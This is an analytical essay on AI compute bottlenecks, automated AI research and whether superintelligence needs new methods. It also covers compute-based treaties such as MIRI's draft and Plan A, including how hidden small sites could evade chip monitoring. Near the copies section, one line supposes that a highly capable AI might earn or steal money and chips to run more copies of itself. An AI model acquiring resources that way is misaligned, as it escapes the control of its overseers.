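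Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought had addressed the objection about compute earlier in 2025, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He argued that estimates of σ from ordinary industries may not apply when research labour becomes vastly more abundant. Very capable AI researchers could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scale and learn more from each one. Better methods would also let the same chips run more experiments. He added that algorithmic progress had not obviously slowed as frontier runs grew, even though companies could run relatively few experiments of that size.

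Davidson's argument depends heavily on judgement, which is where current systems are weakest. In Epoch's test, the models used chip time on reruns that yielded no new information, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied drew conclusions from experiments too small to support them. Systems like these would need more compute per discovery than good human researchers. The historical record is also hard to interpret, because companies were adding researchers and chips at the same time.

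METR's estimate is some evidence against the most pessimistic version, in which σ is about zero, because AI labour could then hardly have caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress. But Anthropic's research compute was also growing quickly. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

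### Who would gain most from AI researchers

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute they use as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour and the compute for experiments and training. Udinmwen reports that some researchers already use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Over 250 working days, that would come to $5.75 million, about 16 times the pay of a junior researcher at OpenAI. A newcomer that gave 100 people this much help would spend $575 million a year, as much as some of the earlier estimates of the cost of developing a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

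If AI systems did all the research, a company with ten times the chips could run ten times as many AI researchers and give them ten times as much total compute for experiments. In the formula, multiplying both K and L by ten multiplies Y by ten, whatever the value of r. A newcomer would no longer need to recruit scarce experts, but its research capacity would depend even more on how many chips it had.

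The leading companies can also use better models than their competitors. Anthropic's staff were working with Mythos Preview in March 2026, the month before the company announced it. In a poll that month, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, although Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

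This advantage could widen the gap between leaders and followers. Suppose that a leader's internal model speeds up its research 1.7-fold, while a follower gets a 1.3-fold speedup from models it can rent or download. After a year, the gap would have grown by about five months of progress at the old pace. It would grow more slowly if the follower could copy the leader's discoveries, and faster if the leader stopped selling access to its best models.

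Theft could remove part of the advantage. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for the first fully capable AI researcher, and perhaps its parameters too. Stolen parameters would give the thief skilled research labour immediately, but the thief would still need chips to run the model and its experiments.

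## Whether superintelligence needs more than today's methods

No one has built a superintelligence, so the evidence about copying and reproducing existing models tells us only indirectly how hard it would be to build one. Researchers disagree about what the first one would take. Some think larger versions of today's systems will be enough, others expect today's systems to get there by automating AI research, and others think someone must first discover a better way for machines to learn.

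Whether superintelligence needs new methods affects who could build it. The companies with the most chips have a large advantage if scaling or automated research is enough. But a new idea could come from a small team and might need much less compute.

### Scaling up today's methods

The case for scaling is that it has worked predictably for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Epoch AI used scaling laws in 2023 to estimate the training compute that would be enough for AI that transforms the economy. Epoch's method, the Direct Approach, asks how long a passage a model can write before an expert judge can tell that no human wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence, roughly in proportion to the removable part of the model's prediction error. Halving that error therefore doubles the length of the passage. Under the scaling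 law L = E + k/C^α, halving it multiplies the compute needed by:

2^(1/α)

That is about 100 if α is 0.15 and about a million if α is 0.05, so a small uncertainty in α makes the forecast very uncertain. Epoch's result is an upper bound, because other routes to the same ability may need less compute. A model that perfectly imitates human writing would still only match people, not exceed them as a superintelligence would have to.

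Language models have also gone further than many sceptics expected. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks a different kind of AI will produce superintelligence, and he used to say that language models would plateau. In early 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau" and said he supposed he would have been surprised by what they can now do, according to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*. He still thought they struggle with problems unlike anything in their training data. A year earlier, he had noted that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove it. The proof weakens his claim that models struggle with unfamiliar problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is weaker evidence about fields where checking is slow.

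Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, doubts that scaling AI up a hundredfold would transform what it can do. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He thinks poor generalization is why a model can score highly on difficult tests and yet introduce a second bug when fixing the first, then bring back the first when fixing the second.

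According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing. Better benchmark scores are therefore compatible with his view, so it is hard to test until somebody says what the missing ability is.

### Letting AI systems find what is missing

Even if scaling alone would not make today's systems superintelligent, they would only need to match people at AI research to be able to look for whatever else is missing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite forecasters whose median dates for AI matching people at this research range from 2028 to 2033. They think automated research might then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario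 published in July 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do not intervene.

The main doubt is whether AI systems can add to human knowledge without people to correct them, since in tests so far they have done most of the engineering well but often chosen poor experiments. In a discussion below the interview with Byrnes, a reader imagined a million copies of a model each working for a week, and the developer then training the next model on what they learned. Byrnes expected errors to build up, because a model trained on its own wrong conclusions becomes more confident in them.

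A model learns nothing from training on an unfiltered sample of its own answers. Distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and they are equal from the start when the model is its own teacher. Any improvement has to come from choosing among the answers or adding outside information, for example by running experiments or asking people. Developers can already do this for programs and proofs. Nobody has shown that it works for research questions whose answers take years to check.

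### Discovering a new way to learn

Sutskever calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". His main evidence is how people learn. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text in a pretraining set and knows far less than a model, but understands what they do know more deeply.

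Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He has pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever accepts only part of this argument, because evolution had already given those teenagers excellent vision. But evolution could not have prepared people for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, so he concludes that people simply have a better learning method.

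Sutskever said he had ideas about what that method is but could not discuss them, and he predicted AI that learns like a person within 5 to 20 years. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* criticises him for giving no evidence for the forecast and not explaining how to get there. His company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach from its rivals', so he has a financial interest in the claim that one is needed.

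He thinks the discovery itself may not take much compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the current era of AI, needed two graphics chips. The experiments that led to the transformer were small too.

Patel objected that people adopted the transformer only after testing it at larger and larger scales, and asked how SSI would recognise the right idea among 50 candidates. Sutskever replied that rivals spend much of their compute on customers and products, so SSI's research budget is closer to theirs than it looks. Patel answered that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said those experiments were spread over many projects, but agreed that much more compute helps a company build the best system. Large companies could therefore overtake a small inventor if they learned of its method.

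### What the human brain suggests about compute

The human brain is the strongest evidence that a cheaper method exists. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it might take to train human-level AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) explains the starting point. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, that makes:

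10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run and about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. At the rental prices used for final runs, it would cost $1.2–2.4 million. The brain also uses very little energy. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) estimates that the brain runs on about 20 watts and that training a frontier model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over 32 years, a brain uses 5.6 megawatt-hours, about 9,000 times less than the training run.

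10¹⁵ FLOP per second could easily be too low. Cotra raised it to 10¹⁶ in several of her calculations, and Sutskever said that neurons may compute more than people think. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a lifetime of computation comes to 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still less than the largest training runs use.

If these estimates are roughly right, developers already have enough compute for AI to learn as efficiently as people do, since they have been training models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP for about five years. They lack the brain's method, which neuroscientists have not yet worked out. The comparison therefore gives researchers a reason to look for a more efficient method, but it does not show where to find one or how long the search will take.

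A newborn's brain also starts with a design that evolution found. The genome specifies the brain's areas and how they broadly connect, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* calls this design the result of "uncountable 'training' trials". Cotra's largest estimate counts the computation in the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history, and her full range is about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. The estimates in between assume that a developer trains a brain-sized neural network on an amount of data that depends on the network's size and on how long each task takes to produce a result.

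No developer could afford close to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, which equals 10²⁴ runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. But engineers do not have to repeat evolution's search. They can aim for intelligence directly, while evolution selected animals for survival, of which intelligence was only one part. They can also work out why a design failed and study the brains that evolution produced. Critics of Cotra's method argue that biology may not reveal how much computation intelligence requires, and that a breakthrough could make all such estimates obsolete.

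### Byrnes's argument that a small team could succeed

Byrnes went much further in his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom", guessing that human-level AI running at human speed would need about as much hardware as one gaming computer's graphics chip, even for training. He put the training compute at a thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s would finish that in about two months and would cost $24,000–48,000 to rent.

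Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a single learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times with small variations. Like Carmack, he argues that the instructions for a brain must be short because they fit into the genome. Humans later invented farming, science and rockets without any major change to their brain design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that developers are making up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

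Byrnes thinks that once somebody had a brain-like algorithm that did anything impressive, superintelligence would take at most about 30 more person-years of work and arrive within two years. The algorithm would not depend on huge collections of human text, so nobody would have to spend years improving the data. Training runs would also be cheap, so researchers could test changes quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also by Byrnes, adds a historical argument. He estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have made language models only about ten times as efficient since 2018. If researchers usually get close to the best version of a method quickly, they would do so with a new method too. He calls this evidence weak.

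Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that useful inventions rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. Researchers have also had little time to try brain-like algorithms in training runs as large as a human lifetime's computation, because runs of that size are new. Even GPT-3, in 2020, used less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

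In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the AI Futures Project's scenario replied that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests the problem is hard. This reply fits the evidence that most algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones.

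An imitation of the brain that stored one byte for each of 10¹⁵ synapses would fill the memory of 12,500 H100s. Byrnes's estimate can be right only if a brain-like algorithm needs far less memory. Nobody has built an algorithm that would settle this, and Byrnes expects that discovering one will take another 5 to 25 years.

### Compute for running enough copies

A developer that trained a superintelligence on a few chips would still need many more chips to run it on a large scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates how much computation this would take. It starts from the same figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, and raises it to 10²⁴ FLOP a year for the hardest tasks because the brain is unusually efficient. The true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower, according to *GATE*.

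At 35 per cent utilisation, one human-speed copy would occupy about three H100s on the brain estimate and about 90 on GATE's:

| Hardware | H100 equivalents | Copies, brain estimate | Copies, GATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small team's machines | 16 | 5 | Less than 1 |
| A 10-megawatt data centre | 10,000 | 3,500 | 110 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 590,000 | 19,000 |
| All operating AI chips, end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 4–5.5 million | 130,000–175,000 |

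Today's language models may already need less computing power than the estimate for the brain. A model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, uses about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP per second to write 100 tokens a second, much faster than a person writes.

Five copies of an AI as capable as a good engineer would not threaten anybody's lead, but if the AI were far more capable, they might earn or steal the money and chips to run more, as Byrnes expects. If the method became public, though, OpenAI could run over 100,000 times as many copies as the small team that invented it.

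### Agreements that depend on scarce compute

Several proposed international agreements would prevent or delay superintelligence by controlling large collections of chips, but their limits on training differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If a human-speed copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as the brain estimate suggests, the second limit would allow 100,000 copies.

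MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

They would also restrict AI research, because better methods would make any fixed limit on compute useless. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as they assume, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² in just over four years. If it falls 16-fold a year, the same drop will take 20 months. They admit that the agreement "would not be robust" to a successful alternative to current AI methods if it needed far less compute.

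In Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the two countries would track 98.5 per cent of chips at audited sites. The plan assumes that it would take about ten years before anyone could do dangerous training on chips too few or too scattered to track. Research would be public, and regulators would slow the improvement of algorithms while the supply of chips kept growing.

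The project expects some cheating. According to *Additional Research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could secretly obtain 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the chips. The scenario's defender, quoted earlier, estimated that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, and a 10 per cent chance of secretly building AI better than top human experts before 2040.

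In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, two members of the project, Larsen and Dean (2026), propose a quicker step that companies could take first. Companies would use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make models more capable, and auditors would check how they use their chips. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by about a year.

### How small a secret site could be

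*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined which parts of such agreements would fail first as dangerous training came to need less compute. Inspectors could still watch known chips and track new ones, because so few factories make them, but finding hidden existing chips would become too difficult much sooner.

A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or chillers that satellites can see. A site with 1,000 has the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Operators could deliberately hide even larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million existing AI chips may have no traceable owner.

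At the speed and utilisation assumed for final runs, sites of these sizes would take this long to train a model:

| Training compute | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 months | 9 years | 91 years | 570 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 days | 11 months | 9 years | 57 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 33 days | 11 months | 6 years |
| 10²² FLOP | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 days | 3 weeks |

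Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP worried some readers. backslashN noted that Plan A can safely make research public only if inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to use it. Another reader concluded that frontier models need less compute than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. Since Plan A would publish those algorithms, secret projects could use them too, and the pause could not last as long.

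Nesov replied that matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make small sites less worrying. A site just large enough for satellites to spot would need most of a year for such a run, even if it ran no experiments.

The disclosure matters less for a large state-run project. Plan A already assumes that such a project might hide 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little over two days. The project would have enough compute for the final run but too little for experiments and for running copies. The disclosure should raise more concern about groups with a few thousand chips, which could now come closer to the frontier than there was previously reason to think.

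If Byrnes is right, none of these sites would need to be large. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites, could complete his 2 × 10²² FLOP run in six weeks. One reader of *AI 2040* therefore wanted governments to ban researchers from sharing new learning algorithms. Another replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A third asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials monitoring each other's laboratories both learned of a very efficient algorithm, since either government could then secretly run it.
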